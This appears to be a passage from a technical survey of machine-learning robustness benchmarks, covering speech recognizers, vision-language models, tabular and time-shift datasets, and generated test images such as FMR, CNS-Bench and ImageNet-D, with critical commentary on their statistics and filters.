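The new benchmark still showed a weakness in the speech recognizer Canary that an existing ranking had not shown. Canary was first on a public leaderboard of speech recognizers, and the large version of OpenAI's Whisper was tenth. But on Shah and colleagues' English scenarios without attacks, Whisper scored 13.0 and Canary 17.5, where lower is better. Canary had particular trouble with echo and with changes of speed and pitch.

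The resulting speech benchmark was harder to share than ImageNet-C. The license of TEDLIUM, a collection of recorded talks, forbids distributing altered copies, so researchers have to create those files themselves with the released code. They also have to recompute adversarial attacks for each model.

### VLM-RobustBench and questions about pictures

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 vision-language models, which answer written questions about an image, with 49 alterations. Of these, 42 have a low, middle and high strength, and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, are either on or off, for a total of $42 \times 3 + 7 = 133$ settings. The alterations include ImageNet-C's families of corruption as well as geometric changes, covered areas, changes of resolution, watermarks and overlaid text.

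The models come from four open-weight families and have at most 30 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial models. The main comparison covers nine of the open-weight models. The questions come from MMBench, which mostly requires looking at the picture, and MMMU-Pro, which has university-level problems that require more reasoning.

Testing nine models on 133 altered versions of the pictures, on the clean pictures and with no picture at all would have required about 8.5 million answers on the full question sets. To keep the work manageable, Saxena and colleagues used a 20% sample of each set, 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which reduced the total to about 1.7 million.

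One paper on vision-language models uses new corruption strengths instead of ImageNet-C's. Its Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, 0.06 or 0.10, so even the high setting falls between ImageNet-C's severities 1 and 2. The paper does not explain the choice in detail. One good reason would be that a question may depend on a small word or a number on a chart, which noise can erase long before it hides a large object such as a dog.

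The most surprising result is that a mild corruption can lower accuracy more than a severe one of a different type. On MMBench, averaged over the nine models, mild glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while the strongest darkening lowered it by only 1.6. The table shows the average points the InternVL3.5 family lost on MMBench.

| Alteration | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarging the picture | 3.8 | 17.6 | 30.6 |
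| Elastic stretching | 0.8 | 7.9 | 26.3 |
| Shot noise | 3.3 | 6.0 | 12.4 |
| Glass blur | 9.8 | 8.3 | 7.1 |
| JPEG compression | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Saxena and colleagues conclude that how damaged an image looks is a poor guide to how hard it is for these models, and that the models are fragile when an alteration moves or resamples pixels. The second conclusion is well supported, because enlarging and stretching were among the worst alterations for every model family. The comparison between glass blur and darkening is weaker evidence for the first, because the two have no common severity scale. As in ImageNet-C, "low" and "high" severity are comparable only within one alteration.

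The models unexpectedly did better on glass blur as its setting rose, and the scale itself may be the reason. Glass blur shuffles neighboring pixels and also smooths the picture, but the listed setting controls only the smoothing. If the shuffling stayed the same, more smoothing could partly hide its effect and make the "high" version easier for the model. The problem would then be how the benchmark labels its levels.

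In 30% of the MMBench cases and 56% of the MMMU-Pro cases, a model lost more accuracy at some level than at the next one up. Saxena and colleagues attribute this to the models' real behavior because they fixed the random seeds, so every run gives the same result. But the results still depend on which questions happened to be in the 20% sample. Based on the published rates at which answers changed, one model's loss under a mild alteration on MMBench is uncertain by about one point either way. Many of the reversals could therefore be noise, although the gap between 8.1 and 1.6 is too large to be explained that way.

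### The benefit of seeing the picture

AlexNet can't read a question, so it can't serve as the reference for these models. Saxena and colleagues still calculate an mCE, with the model that has the lowest clean accuracy in AlexNet's place. They also introduce a score based on how much a model gains from seeing the picture at all. Let $\text{Acc}_{\varnothing}$ be its accuracy with the picture removed. The visual gain and the relative corruption error are

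$$\text{VG} = \text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\varnothing}, \qquad \text{RCE} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{clean}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{altered}}}{\text{VG}} \times 100\%$$

An RCE of 100% means that the model does no better with the altered picture than with no picture. The results for Qwen3-VL-4B, one of the smaller models, show why this is useful.

| | MMBench, mild glass blur | MMMU-Pro, strong elastic stretching |
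|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the clean picture (%) | 88.4 | 31.5 |
| Accuracy with no picture (%) | 40.2 | 24.4 |
| Visual gain (points) | 48.2 | 7.1 |
| Loss from the alteration (points) | 7.0 | 7.4 |
| RCE | 15% | 104% |

The model lost almost the same amount of accuracy on MMBench and MMMU-Pro, but it kept most of the benefit of seeing the image on MMBench and lost all of it on MMMU-Pro. The accuracy drop alone would not show this difference.

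The weakness is again a small divisor, because a visual gain of 7.1 points, measured on 532 questions, could easily be off by several points. Saxena and colleagues interpret Qwen3-VL-4B's average RCE of −6.8% on MMMU-Pro as alterations improving its performance, but the improvement in accuracy is about half a point, or two or three questions. The model may have been unlucky on a few of the clean pictures, which would make all 133 altered versions look better by comparison.

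Keeping the original answers is also riskier here than in ImageNet-C. Mirroring a picture of a cat doesn't change the label "cat", but it does change the answer to a question about which side of the sofa the cat is on. Inverting the colors changes the answer to any question about color. On MMBench, mirroring lowered scores by 6.9 points, turning the picture upside down by 10.3 and inverting the colors by 10.1, but some of the answers counted as errors may correctly describe the altered picture. Each question would need to be checked to see whether the alteration changes its answer.

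Such checks discard a lot of material. To build Distract-Bench, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, 2026) added true but irrelevant information to the images for 800 questions. People then checked every altered image and kept only 506.

Their results also show why a new task may need new alterations. Models trained to reason at length were about as robust to ordinary corruptions as the models they were built from. With the distracting information, one version of Qwen3-VL without such training lost 1.2 points and its reasoning counterpart lost 4.0, a difference that blur or noise would not have revealed.

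### Real shifts have to exist first

A corruption program can produce a preliminary test from any dataset. A test of natural shift needs data from a second source that covers the same classes, a record of where each example came from, and correct labels for both sources. Only 113 of ObjectNet's 313 classes match ImageNet classes and can be used to test an ImageNet model. Adding a hospital to a medical benchmark requires permission to share patients' data and a pathologist to label it.

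Koh and colleagues explain in the WILDS paper why some fields were hard to include. In education, an essay-scoring model should work on new essay topics and for all groups of students. Few standard datasets exist to test this, partly because schools must protect students' privacy and partly because companies own the large standardized tests.

Medicine has more data, but the same record can need a different label after a hospital changes its procedures or the definition of a diagnosis. A robustness benchmark has to exclude this kind of change, called concept shift. Differences in health between groups of patients can also come from unequal access to care, so they don't by themselves show that a model has failed under a shift.

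A new task can also rule out methods that a benchmark is supposed to compare. CORAL and IRM, for example, do not adapt easily to object detection, so Koh and colleagues could not include them in the GlobalWheat comparison.

### TableShift

Banks, hospitals and governments keep much of their data in tables, where each row is a person and each column a fact such as age or income. Corrupting data as ImageNet-C does is not well suited to tables. A photo of a dog with added noise still shows a dog, but adding noise to a blood pressure reading can change the correct label from healthy to hypertensive. Tables also can't be collected from the web in bulk like photos, because many contain personal information.

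In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) searched for public datasets with real shifts and used them to build 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks. Each dataset needed documented columns, at least 1,000 rows and a statistically significant difference between a well-tuned standard model's in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. The table shows five of the tasks.

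| Prediction | Domains differ by | Change in accuracy (points) | Several training domains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a student answer the next question correctly? | School | −34.5 | Yes |
| Will a borrower repay a home equity loan? | Estimated risk | −22.6 | No |
| Will a diabetic patient return to hospital within 30 days? | Source of admission | −5.9 | Yes |
| Will a patient develop sepsis within 6 hours? | Length of stay | −6.1 | No |
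| Does a worker earn at least $56,000? | Region | −1.3 | Yes |

The student data show that the barriers in education can sometimes be overcome. But preparing public data can take a lot of work. The sepsis task combines more than 40,000 files, and the researchers had to record what every column and code meant.

Domain generalization methods need at least two training domains to compare, so they can't run on the five of the 15 tasks that have only one. Gardner and colleagues kept these tasks because real users face the same situation when all their data come from one group.

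The comparison covered 19 methods, and none consistently beat the standard ones. Methods designed for robustness sometimes narrowed the gap between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, but ID accuracy fell when they did. As with many image benchmarks, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy. ID accuracy and the change in the proportion of "yes" labels together explained 99% of the variation in OOD accuracy.

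Label proportions affect what these gaps mean. Suppose 80% of the training group and 60% of the test group have the label "no". A model that always answers "no" would lose 20 points of accuracy without getting worse at telling the two labels apart. A large gap in TableShift may therefore be a reason to change the decision threshold more than to improve the features, although methods designed for label shift did not remove the relationship between label proportions and the gaps.

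### Wild-Time

Time is the easiest domain to record, because most data come with a date. *Wild-Time* (2022) collects seven datasets from different fields in which the data shift over time. It had to change the test procedure as well as the data, because WILDS trains a model once and then tests it, while many deployed models receive new data every month and can be updated.

*Wild-Time* includes a streaming evaluation, in which a model learns from the data in order and is tested on later periods as it goes. This suits methods that learn continually, which a single split into past and future would not test properly. It also requires more training and testing for every method, and someone has to label each new period before it can be used.

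### The sampling argument against fixed test sets

Goldman and Tsotsos (2024), in *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction*, argue that no fixed set of images, however large, can guarantee how a model will perform in the real world, because the images are not a random sample of everything the model might see.

Let $N$ be the number of possible images and $n$ the number in the test set. Let $\bar{p}$ be the model's true accuracy and $\hat{p}$ its accuracy on the test set. The expected squared error of the estimate is

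$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat{p}-\bar{p})^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\rho^2\big]\cdot\frac{N-1}{n}\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)\cdot\sigma^2$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the model's correctness over all images, which is at most 1/4, and $\rho$ is the correlation between whether an image is in the test set and whether the model gets it right. If the collectors tend to choose easy pictures, $\rho$ is positive. We can't calculate $\rho$ from the test set alone, because we would also need to know how the model does on the images left out.

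The only general limit is $\mathbb{E}[\rho^2] \le n/(N-n)$ when the test set is less than half of all images. Substituting this into the formula cancels $n$, so the squared error can be as large as about $\sigma^2$ whether the test set has a thousand images or a billion.

Goldman and Tsotsos then suppose that $\rho$ is about 0.1, which social scientists would call small. The formula implies that a test set would have to contain half of all possible images for its typical error to be within 5 points, which is infeasible with $10^{20}$ possible images.

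This example can't describe a real test set, because by the paper's own limit, a correlation of 0.1 is possible only if the test set contains at least about 1% of all images. For 50,000 images out of $10^{20}$, the correlation $\rho$ can't be larger than about 20 billionths. A 10-point error in a model's estimated accuracy would correspond to a correlation of about 6 billionths, and a 1-point error to about 0.6 billionths. Nobody can intuitively judge which of these a way of collecting photographs produces, so we can't use the formula to tell whether the error is 10 points or 1.

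There is no guarantee that a benchmark result will hold on another dataset or task. Only experiments can show how far off it will be in practice, and they give some reason for concern. The three versions of ImageNetV2 came from the same pool of photographs, but average accuracy differed by 14 points depending on how strictly the photographs were filtered.

The argument is also about one model's accuracy, but researchers mostly use benchmarks to compare models. If a test set contains too many hard pictures, every model's score falls, and much of the error cancels in the comparison. This happened on ImageNetV2, where the order of the models hardly changed. The error may not cancel when the selection favors one kind of model, as it did in ImageNet-A, which was built from pictures that ResNet-50 got wrong.

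Goldman and Tsotsos limit their argument to uses where someone must show that a failure rate is below a set threshold. Random sampling alone would not be enough for these uses. If a model makes no mistakes on $n$ random images, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about $3/n$. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 images without a mistake, and a rate below 1 in 100 million takes 300 million. The labels would have to be just as reliable, and ImageNet's validation labels fall far short.

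The difficulty in estimating accuracy is finding a population from which someone can draw images at random. The population's size matters little, since a random sample of 10,000 images gives an accuracy to within about one percentage point whether the population has a million images or $10^{20}$. Goldman and Tsotsos give the example of a hospital that collects every X-ray it takes in a year. If its X-rays change little from year to year, that collection can serve as a random sample of the ones it will take next. The resulting estimate applies to that hospital, and only while its patients, equipment and procedures stay much the same.

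## Generating shifted test images on demand

Collecting a test set is expensive, and the set doesn't change after publication. Zhang and colleagues, in *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, add that if researchers keep ranking methods on the same images, the top-ranked method may be the one that fits those images best rather than the most robust one. They propose using an image generator to make new test images for each model.

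### Has repeated use spoiled the old test sets?

Despite years of tuning on ImageNet's validation images, newer models kept their lead on ImageNetV2. CIFAR-10 is a harder check because its images are so small that almost any research group can try many models on it. Recht and colleagues also collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10. The best model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, but it stayed ahead of an older ResNet, which fell from 93.5% to 85.2%. The best model lost fewer points partly because it started so close to 100%. Its odds of being right fell by a factor of about 2.9 and the ResNet's by about 2.5, a difference too small to be conclusive with 2,000 images.

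Recht and colleagues suggest two reasons why tuning did so little harm. Researchers mostly act on a test score only when it beats the previous best, so they learn little about the individual test images. The models they train are also fairly similar, which leaves fewer ways to fit a test set by luck. The experiments don't show which reason matters more.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) cites another check, which used ImageNot, a substitute for ImageNet. Six algorithms that had brought progress on ImageNet produced similar gains when researchers trained them on ImageNot.

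Rankings are less stable when the kind of image changes. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 versions of ResNet-50 that had learned their features from unlabeled images. The table shows the accuracy of the top three.

| Training method | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-Sketch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.1 | 61.4 | 18.9 | 19.2 |
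| SwAV | 75.0 | 61.3 | 18.7 | 19.3 |
| MoCo | 74.4 | 61.1 | 24.4 | 26.1 |

Across all 12 networks, the ImageNet ranking has a correlation of 0.92 with the ImageNetV2 ranking but only about 0.6 with the ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch rankings. A lead of less than a point on photographs is therefore weak evidence of a lead on drawings. DINO also leads on ImageNetV2, so these correlations don't show that it overfitted to the validation images.

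The evidence that models have overfitted to particular test images is weak. Better evidence shows that methods overfit to particular kinds of shift. For example, Patch Gaussian lost most of its ImageNet-C gain when it was tested on new corruptions. New images help with overfitting to shifts only if they also contain new kinds of shift.

### Zhang and colleagues' procedure

The procedure uses the model under test, an image generator and three pretrained models that act as judges. The judges are CLIP, a similar model called CoCa, and a ConvNeXt network trained to resist adversarial attacks. For each test image, the program does the following:

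1. The generator, VQGAN, converts the image into a compact code from which it can redraw the picture.
2. The program changes the code slightly, in a direction that raises the tested model's loss on the correct label, and VQGAN draws the result.
3. The judges classify the new picture. If most of them still choose the original label, the program keeps the picture and repeats step 2, up to 50 times in all.
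4. If most of them choose something else, the program stops and returns to the last picture they accepted.

In symbols, the program searches for an altered image $\hat{x}$ that solves

$$\max_{\hat{x}}\ \ell(f(\hat{x}), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(\hat{x}) = y,$$

where $f$ is the tested model, $\ell$ its loss and $h$ the judges' majority vote. This makes it a worst-case test, like an adversarial attack, except that the vote replaces the limit on how much the pixels may change.

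The score, foundation model-oriented robustness (FMR), is the model's accuracy on the altered images (perturbed accuracy, PA) divided by its accuracy on the originals (standard accuracy, SA):

$$\text{FMR} = \frac{\text{PA}}{\text{SA}} \times 100\%$$

An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classifies 76.26% of the original images and 30.59% of the altered ones, so its FMR is 30.59 / 76.26 = 40.1%. Swin, a vision transformer, has an FMR of 67.3%. ConvNeXt has almost the same standard accuracy as Swin, but its FMR is 55.4%.

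The next table compares versions of ResNet-50 on this test and on ImageNet-C.

| ResNet-50 trained with | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | FMR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 39.2 | 40.1 |
| Painted images | 45.2 | 40.1 |
| ANT | 50.4 | 40.1 |
| AugMix | 48.3 | 50.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 58.1 | 55.6 |
| DAT | 68.0 | 68.7 |

ANT and training on painted images helped on ImageNet-C but not on the VQGAN-generated images, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that these methods had fitted the fixed benchmark. Mintun and colleagues' results support this, since both methods kept less of their gain than AugMix on new corruptions. But VQGAN mostly changes a picture's style and color, so a method could improve robustness to real noise and still gain nothing on this test.

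DAT's first place calls for more caution because DAT trains on adversarial images made with VQGAN, the same generator used for the test, so its training images were very close to the test images. With four other generators, ordinary training and ANT still scored about 40% to 43% and AugMix 51% to 52%, but that comparison did not include DAT.

### The judges' mistakes become the benchmark's

No person checks the altered images before they count toward the score. The automated judges may accept images whose labels are no longer correct, or they may make the test too easy by rejecting good images.

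Zhang and colleagues found an example of the second problem when they tested ResNet-18 on nine broad classes, using CLIP to check the images and making larger changes at each step. CLIP accepted only 48% of the altered primates, compared with 82% of all images. ResNet-18 scored 62% on primates and 30% overall, probably because CLIP had accepted only the easy primates. With steps a hundred times smaller, every image passed at least one vote, and the primate score fell to 27%, against 24% overall. Smaller steps even out acceptance across classes, but they don't show that the labels are right, because a first step small enough to change almost nothing will nearly always pass.

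Using three judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. If each is wrong on 10% of images, the majority is wrong on 2.8% when their errors are independent, but on 10% when all three are wrong on the same images. The search makes errors more likely because it keeps changing an image until the vote fails or the steps run out, so many final images are near the limit of what the judges can recognize.

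Zhang and colleagues defend their judges with a statistical argument. Suppose every dataset gives a slightly wrong picture of the world, and the errors are independent with a variance of 1. A model trained on $m$ equally large datasets then has an error variance of only $1/m$. But datasets from the web share many of their biases. If their errors have a correlation of $r$, the variance is

$$r + \frac{1-r}{m},$$

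which never falls below $r$ however many datasets the model learns from.

### Every model gets a different test

The program tailors its changes to the model being tested, so each model gets different images. An experiment on CIFAR-10 that compared an ordinary network with one trained on adversarial images shows why this can be useful.

| Images made against | Ordinary network's FMR (%) | Adversarially trained network's FMR (%) |
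|---|---|---|
| The ordinary network | 57.8 | 96.0 |
| The adversarially trained network | 62.4 | 66.2 |

The other network would have looked almost perfectly robust on a shared test set of images generated to fool the ordinary network. Images generated to fool the other network exposed weaknesses nearly as serious as the ordinary network's.

The drawback is that a network can also score higher because the search worked less well on it. Some networks give the search a poor signal about which changes would lower their accuracy, so they would be tested on easier images. Zhang and colleagues argue that FMR is reliable because it closely tracks PA when several networks are tested on the same images. But FMR is PA divided by SA, and SA varied only from 91% to 95%, so a close match is almost automatic. A better check would compare how the networks rank on images tailored to each of them with how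 they rank on shared images.

The program also needs access to the tested model's internals, which rules out most commercial models, and it must run again for every model. Testing one ResNet-50 took about 15 hours on a single GPU, or 11 with a faster version of the generator. Zhang and colleagues offer two fixed sets, made against ConvNeXt and ViT, but these can become outdated like any other published test.

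### The plate in the grass

Another approach is to generate pictures with a particular shift and test every model on the same ones. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, can follow a written prompt such as "a photo of a plate in the grass". In *Dataset Interfaces*, Vendrow, Jain and colleagues (2023) generated such pictures with Stable Diffusion, and an ImageNet classifier got only 2% of them right.

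The main problem was the empty plates, rather than the grass. ImageNet's plates usually have food on them, while Stable Diffusion's were nearly always empty. The team therefore used textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for each class from ImageNet's own pictures. With the learned word for "plate", accuracy was 90% without grass and 75% with it, but it fell to 6% when they asked for empty plates. They then photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and on grass, to confirm that emptiness was the cause.

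Anyone who had trusted the first result would have tried to make the classifier robust to grass. The pictures were correctly labeled "plate", so checking the labels alone would not have revealed the mistake.

### CNS-Bench varies the strength of a shift

A written request makes snow either present or absent. Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, wanted to increase it gradually, as ImageNet-C does with its severities. They also use a learned word for each class, then train a small set of extra weights, called a slider, for each combination of class and shift:

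$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{slider}}$$

Here $\theta$ stands for Stable Diffusion's weights and $s$ is the strength of the shift, from 0 to 2.5. The slider is off for the first quarter of image generation, when the model lays out the scene, so the dog stays in roughly the same place as $s$ increases and the snow around it deepens.

The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts. Eight shifts are styles, such as cartoon and tattoo, and six are weather or air conditions, such as snow and smog. Training the 1,400 sliders took about 2,000 GPU-hours, and generating 420,000 images took another 350. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, that is about 2 cents for each of the 192,168 images that passed the filter, compared with roughly 50 cents per image for ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

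A slider set to a high strength can distort the object until its class is unclear. In a trial with snow and cartoon style, the share of pictures that no longer clearly showed their class rose from 2% at strength 1 to 29% at strength 2.5. The filter removes any picture that fails at least two of four tests. Two of the tests measure how well the picture matches a description of the class, and the other two measure how similar it remains to the unshifted version.

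To evaluate the filter, 14 graduate students labeled about 2,700 difficult pictures, with two people judging each one. The filter caught 88% of the bad pictures and wrongly removed 12% of the good ones. An earlier filter, based on how well CLIP matched each picture to its class name, caught 90% of the bad pictures but wrongly removed 36% of the good ones, which made the remaining test too easy.

People then checked 300 random pictures from the finished benchmark and found three that didn't show the right class. With a sample of that size, the true share of such pictures could be from about 0.2% to 3%. That share is an average over all shift strengths, so it is probably higher for the strongest shifts.

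### Failure points and changing ranks

Gradual shifts make it possible to find a model's **failure point** on each picture, the lowest strength at which it gives a wrong answer:

$$s_{\text{fail}} = \min\{s : f(x_s) \neq y\}$$

As snow increases, models fail on a few more pictures at each step. With cartoon style, many of the failures occur together around strength 1.5, perhaps because "comic book" is an ImageNet class and models switch to predicting it. An average over all strengths would not show this difference.

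Averages can also hide a change in which model is better. The table gives accuracy over all 14 shifts.

| Network | No shift (%) | Strength 1 (%) | Strength 1.5 (%) | Strength 2 (%) | Strength 2.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91 | 89 | 85 | 80 | 72 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87 | 87 | 86 | 85 | 82 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 92 | 92 | 91 | 89 | 86 |

CLIP is four points behind ResNet-50 at the lowest strength and ten points ahead at the highest, although their averages over all strengths differ by only one point. Someone who expects light snow might therefore choose a different model from someone who expects heavy snow.

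The filter may have raised the scores of CLIP and DINOv2, however, because it uses versions of both to decide which images to keep. Images that either model handles poorly are more likely to be removed before the test. Dünkel and colleagues kept ImageNet-trained networks out of the filter to avoid favoring them, but the same concern applies to CLIP and DINOv2.

The strength scale is also rough. Raising the slider by one step made the picture match the description of the shift better, as measured by CLIP, in only 73% of cases. People could clearly identify the shift in 24% of pictures at strength 1 and 84% at strength 2.5. Many models barely lose accuracy at strength 1 because the shift is often hard to see.

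### Comparisons with real photographs

Dünkel and colleagues compared their generated weather images with OOD-CV, a set of real photographs that includes bad weather. A ResNet-50 trained on OOD-CV's ordinary photographs correctly classified about 95% of the generated images at strengths up to 1.5, and somewhat fewer at higher strengths. On the real bad-weather photographs, its accuracy was 70% in snow, 66% in rain and 63% in fog.

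The team attributes the larger real drop to other differences, such as cropped objects and poor image quality. That is plausible, but generated weather might also be easier than real weather, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations. The fog figure comes from only 24 photographs, so the true accuracy could be from about 40% to 80%.

The evidence is stronger for the generated styles. Training a ResNet-50 on a mixture of CNS-Bench and ImageNet pictures raised its accuracy on ImageNet-R's real renditions from 27% to 38%, but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet by two percentage points. The generated styles must therefore have something in common with real paintings and toys.

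In *ImageNet-D*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion to place objects against unusual backgrounds and give them odd textures and materials. CLIP classified about 94% to 96% of these pictures correctly, compared with 75% on ImageNet. The team then kept only pictures that four chosen models all misclassified, and people checked what remained. This left 4,835 pictures, on which another version of CLIP scored 21.9%.

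For comparison, they applied the same filter to ImageNet, and the same CLIP model scored 11.1% on the real photographs that remained. They conclude that generated pictures expose shared failures about as well as real ones. But the result shows that the filter contributes more to ImageNet-D's difficulty than the strange backgrounds do. CLIP may have scored lower on the real photographs partly because such filters collect mislabeled images, and people checked only the generated set afterward.

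### Models can also overfit to a generator

New pictures from the same generator have the same kind of shift, so a model trained on some of them can improve on the rest without improving as much on real photographs. Zhang, Pan and colleagues gave a ResNet-18 extra training on generated pictures that their four models had classified correctly. Its accuracy rose by 19 points on ImageNet-D, from 8.6% to 27.9%, but by only 5 points on ObjectNet's real photographs, from 21.5% to 26.1%. Extra training on ImageNet instead raised ObjectNet accuracy by 3 points, so training on the generated pictures still had some benefit for real photographs.

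The same thing happened with FMR on CIFAR-10. Training on images from the test's generator raised a network's score from 58% to 79%, even though the generator made new images against the retrained network. The network's accuracy on ordinary pictures fell from 95% to 87%. A model can therefore still adapt to the generator's style, even though generating images on demand prevents it from memorizing the test.

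A generator is also limited by its training data. Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION, so the snow and cartoons it generates resemble pictures already in the training data of web-trained models. LAION-C uses artificial distortions to try to avoid this overlap.

### What people still have to check

Automatic filters now do much of the label checking, but people still had to provide the labels used to evaluate CNS-Bench's filter, and 679 crowd workers helped check ImageNet-D. Filtering can also make a test less varied. Vendrow and colleagues chose a threshold that would reject about a fifth of ImageNet's own validation images, and only 30% of their images of an object with a person passed both of the filter's tests.

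Someone also has to look for unrequested changes, such as the missing food. A program can test for a confusion that its makers have thought of, but people found the missing food by comparing generated pictures with real ones. If a generated test suggests a serious weakness, taking a few photographs of the same situation is an easy way to confirm it.

These systems have mostly been used to test object recognition in everyday pictures. ImageNet-D also tested models that answer questions, but it asked them to choose between the right class and one wrong one, so their scores can't be compared with a classifier's score over 1,000 classes. One of these models, LLaVA, scored 49.7%, which is no better than guessing.

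Medical images are harder to test this way because general-purpose models are poorly suited to judging them. Zhang and colleagues suggest using specialist models as judges instead. To build a test of tumor detectors, a hospital would then need a model that can already detect whether an altered scan still shows a tumor. A hospital that had such a model and trusted it would have less need for the test; otherwise, a pathologist would have to check the images.
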